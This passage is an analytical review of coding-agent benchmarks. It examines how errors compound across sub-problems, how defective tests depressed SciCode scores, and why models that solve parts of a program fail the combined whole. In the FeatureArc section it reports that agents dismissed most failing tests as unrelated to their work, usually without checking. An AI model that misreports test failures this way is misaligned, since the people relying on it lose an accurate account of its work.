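The Princeton and Berkeley Lab lists are not comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at most two problems on the Princeton list but nine on the Berkeley Lab list. Background text may account for much of this difference, but the software around the model also affects the score. On the Princeton list, o4-mini at its low reasoning setting solved six, four or three problems depending on the agent program.

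### Faulty tests

By mid-2026 the leading sub-problem scores were close together, and new models hardly improved on old ones. Hu and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was at fault and checked all 65 test problems. They found 263 defects. Of these, 192 could cause the tests to reject correct code, affecting 155 sub-problems in 58 problems. They excluded one further problem because its description doesn't determine a single answer, which leaves 64 problems with 287 sub-problems. All earlier scores out of 65 include the excluded problem.

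The most common defect was a test that required a particular choice the instructions didn't specify. In one problem, two equally valid ways of factoring a matrix give opposite signs in the last column, and the test accepted only one. Some stored answers were wrong. Other tests required more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides, or a particular sequence of random numbers. Recognising 150 of the 192 defects took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

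SciCode's validation process was poorly suited to finding such errors. At least two scientists from the same field reviewed each problem, followed by one from another field, but they didn't have to solve it. GPT-4 attempted the problems instead, and the scientists examined its answers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that SciCode's reference code passed only 48 of the 50 development sub-problems. It also describes contradictory instructions in these problems and tests too weak to tell different outputs apart.

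A correct program can still pass a faulty test if it happens to use the convention the test expects. If all 155 affected sub-problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 46% on sub-problems or solved more than six of the 64 problems. The best models scored 60% and solved 17 problems.

Hu and colleagues corrected the instructions and tests, then ran 12 models from 2026 on the original and corrected versions, with background text. The table's last column gives the product-rule prediction for the corrected version, using the average length of 4.48.

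| Model | Original: sub-problems | Original: whole tasks | Corrected: sub-problems | Corrected: whole tasks | Product rule, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 23.4% | 98.3% | 92.2% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 20.3% | 95.1% | 90.6% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 17.2% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6% | 18.8% | 92.0% | 84.4% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 23.4% | 89.5% | 81.2% | 61% |
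| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 26.6% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0% | 25.0% | 92.3% | 78.1% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2% | 17.2% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 63% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9% | 23.4% | 91.3% | 76.6% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 21.9% | 89.2% | 76.6% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 15.6% | 84.3% | 70.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 9.4% | 83.7% | 68.8% | 45% |

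Whole-task scores rose more than sub-problem scores, by 53 to 70 points against 29 to 40, because a single false failure fails a whole problem. To isolate the effect of the tests, Hu and colleagues also used the corrected tests to regrade programs that the models had written for the original version. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview went from 130 to 160 correct sub-problems, while its solved problems more than tripled, from 6 to 19. GPT-5.5 went from 160 to 200 sub-problems and from 13 to 25 problems. When GPT-5.5 wrote new programs from the corrected instructions, it solved 273 sub-problems and 58 problems.

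Most of the gain in sub-problem scores therefore came with the new instructions, which may have made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues argue that they added only what a well-defined problem needs and left the science as hard as before. That seems plausible for additions such as a previously unstated sign convention, but the same team made all the corrections and did all the reviews. The programs were also newly generated, so chance could have raised or lowered their scores.

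The corrections also changed the rankings. For these 12 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.55 on the original tests and 0.83 on the corrected ones. Kimi K3 had the highest sub-problem score on the original tests but tied for ninth in corrected whole-task scores, while Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth in whole-task scores after the corrections. Neither original score predicted the corrected whole-task ranking well, with correlations of about 0.3 for both. Nearly all of these scores come from single runs, and some scores differ by only one or two problems, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

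### Where the remaining failures fall

The corrected results are a better test of the product rule than the 2024 results, because variation in length matters less at high success rates. For the two models with the highest sub-problem scores, even the simple calculation is accurate to within a point. GPT-5.6 Sol failed five sub-problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed eight, each in a different problem. With so few failures, any error in the prediction would be small.

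For the other ten models, the prediction is 8 to 24 points too low. Problem length can't explain all of this gap. For Claude Fable 5, even the most favourable distribution of lengths with a median of three and a maximum of 15 would give only about 70%, compared with an actual score of 81.2%. Its 30 failed sub-problems were concentrated in 12 problems. GPT-5.5's failures were also concentrated, with 14 in six problems, so it solved two more problems than Gemini 3.5 Flash despite failing six more sub-problems.

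Both the protocol and the test software could concentrate failures in this way. The paper isn't entirely clear about its protocol. It states that a function may call the reference versions of earlier functions, but also that early failures contaminate later steps, which would fit a carried-over start. As for the test software, one problem loads a plotting library missing from the older of two software environments, so every function in that problem failed there, whatever the model had written. Hu and colleagues avoided this by accepting code that passed in either environment. This changed eight sub-problems and two whole problems from fail to pass for GPT-5.5, and seven sub-problems but no whole problems for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

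Missing knowledge is another likely cause. Hu and colleagues ran five of the models on the corrected version without background text, which is closer to the standard setup. GPT-5.5 fell to 82.6% of sub-problems and 65.6% of problems, Claude Opus 4.8 to 81.9% and 57.8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 80.5% and 51.6%. Their sub-problem scores differ by at most about two points, but their whole-task scores differ by as much as 14 points, or nine problems. In one problem, all three models replaced an unusual equation in the instructions with the standard textbook version, an error that can affect every function that uses the equation.

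These scores are far above those of 2024, when the best model, without background text, solved 28.5% of sub-problems and 7.7% of problems. Part of the increase comes from the corrected tests, but Hu and colleagues didn't rerun the older models, so the size of that part is unclear.

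## What is lost when an agent builds on its own earlier code?

ChainSWE, released in July 2026, shows how much agents lose when they build on their own earlier code, which SciCode's published scores do not. Jin and colleagues tested agents on the same bugs both with and without the agent's own earlier code as the starting point. The 304 bugs form 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long, and the bugs in a chain affect some of the same files, functions or classes. An agent solves a chain if it fixes every bug in it.

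The success rate per bug was 58.9% when the agent started from reference code and 36.5% when it started from its own earlier code. The share of chains solved fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. For three bugs, the product rule gives 20.4% with reference code, almost exactly the observed rate, but 4.9% with the agent's own code, less than a third of the observed rate.

### Why so few chains are lost

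The success rates by position, averaged over the seven models, explain the difference. The first three columns cover only the three-bug chains.

| Start | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 55.4% | 62.8% | 64.9% | 20.0% |
| Carried-over | 55.8% | 34.9% | 21.9% | 17.0% |

Both conditions start the first bug from the same code, and their success rates agree. By the third bug, agents working on their own code succeed only a third as often as agents working on correct code. With their own code, agents fixed the third bug in 21.9% of runs and all three bugs in 17.0%, so about four-fifths of the runs that fixed the third bug also fixed the first two. Agents that had failed an earlier bug fixed the third at most about 12% of the time on their own code, but at least half the time on correct code.

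Those later fixes raise the per-bug score, but a chain that has already failed still counts as failed. Fully solved chains contribute about 20 points of the 58.9% and 17 points of the 36.5%. Isolated fixes in failed chains contribute the rest, which fell by half, from about 39 points to 19.5. Error propagation therefore lowered the sub-problem score much more than it lowered whole-chain success.

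Even among runs that fixed the first bug, fewer went on to fix the others when the agent carried over its own code (30%) than when it started from reference code (36%). The horizon residual is correspondingly small, at ln(20.4/17.0), or about 0.2.

The close agreement between 20.4% and 20.0% is partly luck. Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if Qwen3.7-Max, a model outside the seven, fixed more than half of the chain's bugs from reference starts. This removed the chains in which failures were most concentrated, so the remaining failures were probably spread more evenly. For a given average, a more even spread lowers whole-chain success. GPT-5.5's success rates from reference starts at the three positions multiply to 33%, for example, but it solved only 24% of the chains. Because of the filter, the 58.9% also describes only chains that are manageable when the earlier code is correct. On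 unfiltered chains, both that rate and the gap might be smaller.

The exact size of the gap is also uncertain because an appendix table is hard to reconcile with the table of overall results. The appendix table splits the results by source dataset and gives carried-over rates from 37.2% to 68.2%. All of these exceed the overall average of 36.5%, which is impossible if both tables cover the same runs. The appendix table also shows that a carried-over start is worse, but by only 2 to 10 points.

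### Omitted and excess edits

In the simplest of their three agent configurations, Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. In 318 of these (48%), the same model had fixed the bug from a reference start. They conclude that the accumulated code caused these 318 failures, but a model may also fix a bug in one run and miss it in the next by chance. The number of bugs fixed only from the agent's own code would indicate how often that happens, and they don't report it. The success rates by position are better evidence, because chance would not produce a gap of 43 points on the third bug and none on the first. (Those rates also imply about 900 later failures in this configuration, so the 663 probably cover only some of the runs.)

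In failures that could be traced to a single shared file, the agent had left out an edit the developers made in about nine cases for every one in which it had added an edit they didn't make. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced the second bug but never changed the faulty file. It then failed to fix the third bug, which it had fixed when it started from correct code. In another chain, GPT-5.5 changed a file that the developers' second fix had left alone. The third bug involved the same file, and four tests that had passed before now failed.

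An omitted edit is not always the agent's mistake. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the bug report named only two of the five files in the developers' fix. The agent changed those two, and a later test failed because it relied on changes in the other three. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from requirements that an agent could not have inferred from the earlier bug reports.

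Two features of the comparison may widen the gap. A later bug's pass-to-pass tests can include tests for an earlier bug, so an agent that left the earlier bug unfixed may fail the later one even if it fixes the new bug correctly. Agents given the reference start also saw the developers' tests for earlier bugs, which can reveal names and conventions. This second effect is probably small, because when Cuadron and Gupta made such tests visible in their own benchmark, the success rates of the two models with clean data rose by only 4 to 5 points.

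### Scores on milestones

Deng and colleagues report an even larger drop on SWE-Milestone, which they introduced in March 2026 and have since revised. Strong models scored above 80% when they started each of its 98 milestones from correct code. When they built on their own code throughout a project, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

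These scores are not success rates. Each milestone has tests for new behaviour and tests for old behaviour, and the score combines them as follows:

- Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent's code passes.
- Precision is (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1), where "fixed" is the number of new tests passed and "broken" is the number of old tests that now fail.
- The milestone's score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

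If an agent passes 15 of 20 new tests and breaks 10 old ones, its recall is 75%, its precision is 16/26, or 62%, and its score is 68%. A milestone has 6,218 old tests on average, so breaking a tiny fraction of them can lower the score a lot. Deng and colleagues average the scores within each project and then across the seven projects.

Compounding lowers the chance of finishing a whole project but doesn't affect an average over milestones, so it cannot explain the drop from 80% to 38%. Something about working on their own code, or in one long run, must have made the agents worse at individual milestones.

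For the same reason, the figures don't test the product rule. Multiplying partial-credit scores doesn't give a probability, and the paper doesn't report the share of projects completed, so there is nothing to compare the product with. The paper does report that the best agent passed every test on 13.37% of milestones, but this is also an average over milestones. The milestones that agents fully solved were mostly early ones that depend on few others.

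The score above 80% is also partly due to how the benchmark was built. Reviewers had a strong agent attempt each milestone separately and added missing details to the specifications until leading models typically reached 80% to 90%. This is a reasonable way to remove unfair tasks, and the reviewers also looked for problems in continuous runs. But the high score on separate milestones is weak evidence of how agents would do on less carefully specified ones.

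Deng and colleagues argue that agents keep their ability to add features and mainly fail at protecting existing behaviour. In their continuous runs, recall rose steadily over a project while precision levelled off. But recall must have suffered too, because under their formula an average score of 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%, and the highest recall in any continuous run was 56%.

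They also tracked individual broken tests through Claude Opus 4.6's runs. Inherited failures made up a growing share of the problems at later milestones, and an AI reviewer attributed about 57% of the error events to faulty logic. This is compatible with the nine-to-one ratio in ChainSWE, which compares only omitted edits with excess ones and excludes incorrect edits made in the right place.

A similar gap can arise without any error propagation. In *EvoCode-Bench*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 26 tasks averaging about nine rounds each. They ended an attempt at the first failed round and gave no credit for later rounds, so an agent never built on a failure. Most agents still scored 22 to 40 points lower than they did from reference starts. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 78.9% of rounds from a reference start. If it passed each round with that probability, a single attempt at a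 nine-round task would earn 37% of the credit on average. Its actual score was 44.0%, but that score counts the best of four attempts. With four independent attempts, the expected score would be 74%. The correct prediction depends on how often the four attempts failed in the same places, so the gap doesn't show how much the agent's own code lowered its score.

### Features built in stages

*FeatureArc*, published in October 2026, comes closer to testing whole-task success. Ten agents built 73 features of two to ten stages each, for software written in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. An agent kept its code and conversation from one stage to the next but was never told whether it had passed. A final set of hidden tests checked the complete feature.

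The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs but completed the feature in only 28.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features. The typical feature has between three and four stages, so the compounding chance of failure at each stage would be enough to cause a large drop.

Of the 730 runs, 525 failed at least one stage, and only 14 of these went on to pass the final tests. The other 205 passed every stage, and all but 11 of them also passed the final tests. So 1.5% of runs failed because sound stages did not combine into a working whole. This share would appear to be about a fifth if one counted only the 13.2% of runs that first failed at the third stage or later and left out the 20.7% that first failed at the second.

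Agents met the next stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Three AI models read the records of the failed later stages and attributed 72.9% of these failures at least partly to defects from earlier stages, and 47.1% entirely. One of the paper's authors labelled 90 stages without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them every time. The labels are therefore reliable as descriptions, but they don't prove that the agent would have succeeded with correct earlier code.

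### Would hard features have failed anyway?

A sceptic could say that agents fail one stage after another because some features are hard, whatever code they start from, and that failing one stage does not cause failures in later ones.

*FeatureArc* partly answers this objection by comparing agents on the same stage of the same feature. In 109 stages, some agents had passed the previous stage and others had failed it. Averaged over these stages, agents succeeded 72.6% of the time if they had passed the previous stage and 29.0% of the time if they had failed it. This 43.6-point gap is only slightly smaller than the 47.6-point gap in the raw figures, so differences in difficulty between features and stages explain little of the raw gap.

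The agents that passed the previous stage were probably stronger on average, but this can't explain most of the 43.6-point gap either. When every earlier stage was correct, the best agent passed later stages 79.2% of the time and the worst 60.0%, a difference of 19.2 points. Correct earlier code might still help less than the 43.6 points suggest, because an agent may misunderstand a feature from the beginning and repeat the misunderstanding at every stage. The agents also kept their conversations, so an early mistake could have influenced them through their own messages as well as through the code.

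To rule this out, the same agent has to attempt the same request from two versions of the code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once on the developers' code and once on their own. Each task began in a new conversation, so only the starting code differed. The table separates cases by whether the agent's own code already failed tests for earlier tasks.

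| Agent's own starting code | Cases | Change in success on the new task | New and earlier tests all pass, developers' code | New and earlier tests all pass, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Part of the loss arises because hard tasks tend to occur together. Even when agents started from the developers' code, they scored 23.7% on tasks that followed their own failures, against 54.3% otherwise. But in those same cases, starting from faulty code lowered the score on the new task alone by another 7.6 points (95% interval 5.6 to 9.7). Ordinary variation between runs doesn't account for this drop, because on the first task in each sequence, where both conditions used identical code, the second set of runs scored 1.8 points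 higher.

The fall from 23.7% to 1.9% is less informative about how hard the new task became, because in those cases an agent could pass all the tests only by also fixing an old fault it had not been asked to fix.

In one of the paired cases, an agent had to change how a program parsed its input, and it wrote code that split the input into lines incorrectly. It reused this faulty logic on the next task and failed. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

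Cuadron and Gupta ran a similar comparison on their series of 20 requests. After a single undetected mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by 18 points on average. Part of this rise occurred because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But agents still failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often when working on the developers' code than on the faulty code.

The causal effect is therefore real, but its size varies widely, from under 8 points in one experiment to as much as 19 in the other. The gap in *FeatureArc* is larger than either, though some of it may come from misunderstandings that persisted from stage to stage. The size of the effect probably also depends on how closely the stages depend on each other. A broken `read_readings` will ruin the monthly medians in the weather program, but would do little harm to a separate function that prints a help message.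 In *FeatureArc*, every stage extends the same feature, and more than half of the files that a later stage changes had already been changed in an earlier one. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, 55 of the 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier ones.

### Code that passes its tests

Agents' code might also be harder to extend even when it works, for instance because it is badly organised. In recent experiments, this effect was small or absent. Pan and colleagues removed the few later tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved, along with some that wouldn't run. On the remaining tasks where the starting code passed all earlier tests, agents scored 2.7 points higher when building on their own code than on the developers' code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Cuadron and Gupta let agents retry each request until their code passed the hidden tests, then compared that code with the developers'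 as a starting point for the next request. Depending on the model, scores with the agents' code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found a larger loss. They removed the contents of selected functions from existing projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. They then gave each agent the same follow-up task on its own version and on the human one. Success was lower on the agent's version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points.

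This finding deserves less weight for current agents. The four models, which include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are older than those in the other two experiments, each result comes from a single run, and one set of comparisons uses only 16 tasks. But Patel and colleagues also found a plausible reason for the losses in how the code checked inputs and handled errors, where the differences were clearest. The usual measures of complexity explained little. The differences may be defects that the existing tests didn't cover, so code that passes its tests could still cause errors in later code.

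### The same pattern over twenty requests

Cuadron and Gupta's ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests when they started from correct code, and 74% when they worked through a series building on their own code. By a rough product-rule calculation, agents would complete 36% of twenty-request series at 95% per request, and about 0.2% at 74%.

The agents completed 39% of series without failing a request or breaking a working test. As in ChainSWE, this rate is close to the prediction from reference starts and far from the other prediction, because an agent that has made no mistakes is still working on sound code.

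Agents could still repair the damage in later requests, and they left 51% of series in full working order. Of the series in which something went wrong, about a fifth ended with every required test passing, which is a high rate compared with the 14 recoveries in *FeatureArc*. One reason may be that the requests are smaller. The developers' change for a typical request came to 73 lines, against 426 lines of source code for a stage in *FeatureArc*. The benchmark also stopped checking behaviour that a later request had replaced, so the tests may no longer have covered some faults that were never repaired.

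Errors carried forward from earlier code reduce whole-task success mainly when they prevent the agent from recovering. If agents could reliably find and repair their early mistakes, they would successfully complete far more of these series of sub-problems.

### Finding the error

Agents rarely notice their earlier mistakes. In *FeatureArc*, the agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Detection therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair, although the errors that agents noticed may have been easier to repair.

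Agents' own tests gave little warning of failure. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages where the agent's last test failed. When the previous stage had failed and the agent's own last test passed, only 24.5% of stages passed the hidden tests.

Agents also usually dismissed the test failures they did see. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

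An agent's tests can contain the same misunderstanding of the task as its code. If a model treats blank days as zero degrees, it may write a test for `read_readings` that expects zeros, and the faulty function will pass. Hidden tests could also cause failures wrongly, by checking for something that nobody had specified. *FeatureArc* reports that one author checked 60 stages in which the agent had tested every listed requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 46, the first expectation that the code failed was stated in the specifications or followed from them, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code.

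*SWE-Residual* (2026) describes a related habit, which it calls acceptance bias. Five agents did substantially worse on tasks that already contained someone's earlier work than on the same tasks from a clean start. In the failed runs, they relied on the inherited work to decide what was left to do and didn't check that work against the original request.

Asking another model to review the code doesn't solve the problem, at least with current models. Cuadron and Gupta paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same requests and showed them to ten models one at a time. The models could run their own tests but judged only 53% of the solutions correctly. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect solutions, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

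Outside information helps much more. In another experiment, a short message told the agent when a request had failed verification, without further detail, and the agent had one chance to repair its work. The share of series completed rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. However, the message also led to 47 to 294 extra model calls per series, and the share of series in which agents broke working behaviour rose by 3 to 9 points.

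This experiment is further evidence that the faulty code causes the later failures. When an agent repaired its mistake, it failed the next request no more often than it did on code that had passed from the start. When the mistake remained, it failed as often as after any other undetected mistake. Starting fresh on the same code without the message made no difference. Even with the message, agents failed to fix more than half of their mistakes. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the message without test names for three rounds.

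## Can a model write every part of a program and fail to combine them?

A model may solve two problems separately but fail a program that needs both, even when it writes all the code from scratch. Faulty earlier code therefore can't explain every failure on a whole task. The composition gap is the share of cases in which a model solves every part but fails the whole.

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, used a benchmark called EvoEval to measure how often models solve two problems but fail their combination. They had GPT-4 write 100 new problems, each merging the ideas of two HumanEval problems. GPT-4 also drafted the reference solutions and tests, which the researchers checked by hand. When tested, GPT-4 solved both original problems for 93 of the combined problems but failed 43 of those 93, a composition gap of 46%. Claude 3 had a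 larger gap of 57%, failing 46 of the 81 combined problems whose parts it had solved.

A merged problem can contain logic that neither original had, so Xia and colleagues also built 1,074 plain chains, in which the second function takes the first one's result. GPT-4 solved 75% of the chains whose parts it had solved, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 47%. Even a plain chain can introduce a new case. One chain adds two numbers and then multiplies the odd digits of the sum, which the second step's description assumes is a positive integer. If the numbers are −5 and 2, the sum is negative, and the description doesn't cover it.

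Xia and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, splitting 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller problems each. GPT-4 solved 47 of the originals, but it solved both halves of only 37 of those. Claude 3 failed 11 originals but solved both halves of six of them. Xia and colleagues suggest that models partly reproduce solutions from their training data, which would help with a well-known problem but not with its unfamiliar halves. The tests may also contribute, because a test of one part alone can use inputs that never arise in the full program. For instance, `write_report` might fail a test with an empty list of months, although `monthly_median` never produces one.

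### Functions that call other functions

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*, asked models to solve a short problem and then a harder one that uses the function from the first. The model o1-mini solved 97.6% of the original HumanEval problems and 76.2% of the harder versions. This drop overstates the difficulty of combining functions, because the harder problems are designed to add new difficulty of their own. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the second score to 84.8%, so part of the drop probably came from misunderstanding the request. Some programs failed because they used undefined functions or variables.

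The pattern of calls between functions matters too. *DynaCode* (2025) nested short Python problems in 16 patterns and tested 12 models. The models did well when the functions called one another in a line, but struggled when the calls branched.

*CodeFlowBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of writing the same dependent functions. In one, the model saw every function's description and wrote all the code in a single answer. In the other, it wrote one function per turn, building on the earlier ones, with an overview of the problem but no descriptions of the later functions. On 1,000 competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash solved 65.5% in a single answer and 48.4% in turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47.9% to 31.6%, and GPT-5 from 37.6% to 26.5%. Errors in earlier functions may explain some of the drop, but a model that sees all the descriptions can also design the functions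 to fit together.

*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested larger units, called classes. A class is a group of functions, called methods, that share data, and the 300 classes tested have an average of 9.3 methods each. The table compares the share of correct methods with the share of fully correct classes. The fourth column applies the product rule to 9.3 methods, and the last column gives the result when models wrote each method separately and a script assembled them.

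| Model | Correct methods | Correct classes | Product rule | Correct classes, methods written separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-480B | 84.2% | 45.6% | 20% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 83.0% | 45.1% | 18% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 44.7% | 13% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.2% | 40.5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.3% | 27.9% | 1% | 17.7% |

The gap between method and class scores doesn't by itself support Chen and colleagues' interpretation that models coordinate methods badly. If failures in a class's nine methods were independent, even fewer classes would be correct.

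The last column is much better evidence. Every model did worse when it wrote the methods without seeing the others, even though it had the same outline of the class. In one case, the class stored an identifier as `_session_id` but a method referred to it as `session_id`, and either name would have worked if both had used it.

Annotators also examined 500 classes in which some methods worked. They attributed 56.2% of the failures to faulty logic, 38.0% to broken dependencies and 2.6% to integration. But the dependency errors include missing shared data and changed function inputs, which are also mismatches between parts, so mismatches are a common cause of failure.

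### How CodeWalk chains problems

*CodeWalk*, from October 2026, tests newer models on longer combinations. It treats existing small problems as points in a network and links two of them if they can be combined. A script starts at one problem, follows links until it has N problems, and joins them into one program. The script keeps the result only if the combined reference solution passes the final check and the task still needs solving. This process uses no language model.

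There are four kinds of task:

- **Bug repair.** The agent must fix N bugs in one project, each of which shares a file with at least one other. It sees the failing tests but no bug reports.
- **Proof completion.** The program is a chain of functions in the language Rust, and the model must supply the annotations that let a tool called Verus prove it correct.
- **Complexity analysis.** The model reads a chain of Python functions and chooses one of seven classes for how the running time grows with the size of the input.
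- **Clone equivalence.** The model reads two chains of Java methods and decides whether they always give the same result.

The table gives the share of tasks solved. The figures in brackets are product-rule predictions based on each model's success rate at N = 1.

| Task and model | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 86.5% (100%) | 78.6% (100%) | – |
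| Bug repair, Kimi K3 | 82.0% | 61.5% (67%) | 43.5% (55%) | – |
| Bug repair, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% (19%) | 6.5% (8%) | – |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0% | 69.0% (88%) | 35.0% (83%) | 0% (54%) |
| Proofs, Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% (77%) | 57.9% (68%) | 0% (28%) |
| Proofs, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 0% (1%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Complexity, GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 65.0% (47%) | 57.5% (33%) | 35.0% (2%) |
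| Complexity, Kimi K3 | 63.8% | 60.0% (41%) | 48.8% (26%) | 38.8% (1%) |
| Complexity, Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 3.8% (29%) | 1.3% (16%) | 1.3% (0%) |
| Equivalence, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 90.2% (98%) | 89.3% (96%) | 72.3% (89%) |
| Equivalence, Kimi K3 | 95.3% | 87.8% (91%) | 90.5% (87%) | 73.3% (62%) |
| Equivalence, Qwen3.5-9B | 79.1% | 57.3% (63%) | 50.0% (49%) | 10.8% (10%) |

*CodeWalk* concludes that combining problems costs more than independent failures would. In bug repair and proof completion, the two strong models bear this out.

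GPT-5.6 Sol fixed all 200 single bugs but failed more than a fifth of the three-bug tasks. *CodeWalk* calls a failure an interference error if the model had fixed each of the bugs separately, so all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures counted as interference errors. This doesn't show that one repair disrupted another. In the three-bug tasks, the agent also had to work out how many bugs were causing a mixed list of failing tests, and it had the same budget as for one bug: 100 turns, $1.50 and 25 minutes.

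Proof completion adds work where functions connect. Verus might prove that `read_readings` returns a list of temperatures, but a proof of `monthly_median` may need the list to be non-empty. Both functions could be correct even though the guarantee for the first is too weak to prove the second. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Kimi K3 on single proofs but much worse on chains of three. No model completed a chain of ten. Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at that length, but all 19 left out required parts of the specification.

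In clone equivalence, the models became biased towards judging chains different. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 98% of equivalent chains at one step but only 46% at ten, where it still recognised 99% of the chains that differed. To confirm that two chains are equivalent, a model has to check every pair of methods, whereas a single difference is often easy to spot.

### Why complexity scores fall so slowly

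Complexity analysis goes against *CodeWalk*'s general conclusion. At ten steps, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 35.0% of the tasks, about fifteen times the predicted share.

Suppose one function squares a number n, which takes the same time for any n, and the next counts up to the result. The second function is linear, meaning its running time grows in proportion to the number it receives. But it receives n², so the chain takes quadratic time in n, although neither function is quadratic by itself. *CodeWalk* discards chains whose answer matches the class of their slowest part, so a model can't succeed on the longer chains just by finding that part.

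The model only has to give one answer for the whole chain, so the product rule, which assumes it must classify all ten functions correctly, does not apply. A mistake about a fast function often leaves the answer unchanged, and two mistakes can cancel out. With seven classes to choose from, a random guess is also right about 14% of the time, however long the chain is. Long chains may be even easier to guess, because the filter kept only 3.6% of candidate chains of length ten and may have left a narrow range of answers.

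From one function to ten, GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell by about half, a loss of roughly 7% of the remaining success for each added function. This is much slower than the 31% loss per added function that the product rule implies. The early differences are also uncertain because there were 80 tasks at each length, so the drop from 68.8% to 65.0% is only three tasks.

Qwen3.5-9B's drop from 53.8% to 3.8%, a lower score than guessing would have earned, has a different cause. In nearly all its failures on chains, the model didn't produce an answer within the limit of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models write) and 300 seconds. It needed too much text to reason about two functions, so its score doesn't show how often it would have combined them correctly with a larger budget. *Playing Psychic* (2026) found similar failures in two older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which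 often repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

### Two problems in one context

To support their claim that problems interfere with each other in a shared context, Wolf and colleagues measure difficulty by generation complexity, the average number of attempts a model needs for one correct solution, or 1 divided by its success rate. Success rates of 50% and 20% correspond to complexities of 2 and 5. If the model solves the problems in separate contexts and only the joined program has a test, it needs 2 × 5 = 10 attempts on average, as the product rule implies. Their theorem states that, with high probability, a shared context needs more:

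N(both) ≥ N(first) × N(second) × e^(Δ(L₁ + L₂)/4).

Here N is the generation complexity, and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths, in tokens, of the shortest correct solutions to the two problems. Δ is positive and depends on how strongly one problem interferes with writing a solution to the other.

The proof treats the disturbance as random noise in the scores that determine the next token. The noise is as likely to favour the correct token as a wrong one, but the two effects don't cancel. Suppose the correct token has a 90% chance at each of two steps, with one wrong alternative. At the first step, noise multiplies the odds of the wrong token by 7.4, and at the second it divides them by 7.4. The correct token's chances become 55% and 98.5%, so the chance of getting both right falls from 81% to 54%. These losses multiply over a long solution.

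The theorem assumes that the noise is symmetric and bounded and that solutions are long. It also assumes that only a limited number of solutions are correct, because noise that makes one correct solution less likely may make another more likely. Its most important assumption is that the model never gives the correct token a probability close to 1. When the probability is that high, as it often is in routine code, the same noise has almost no effect.

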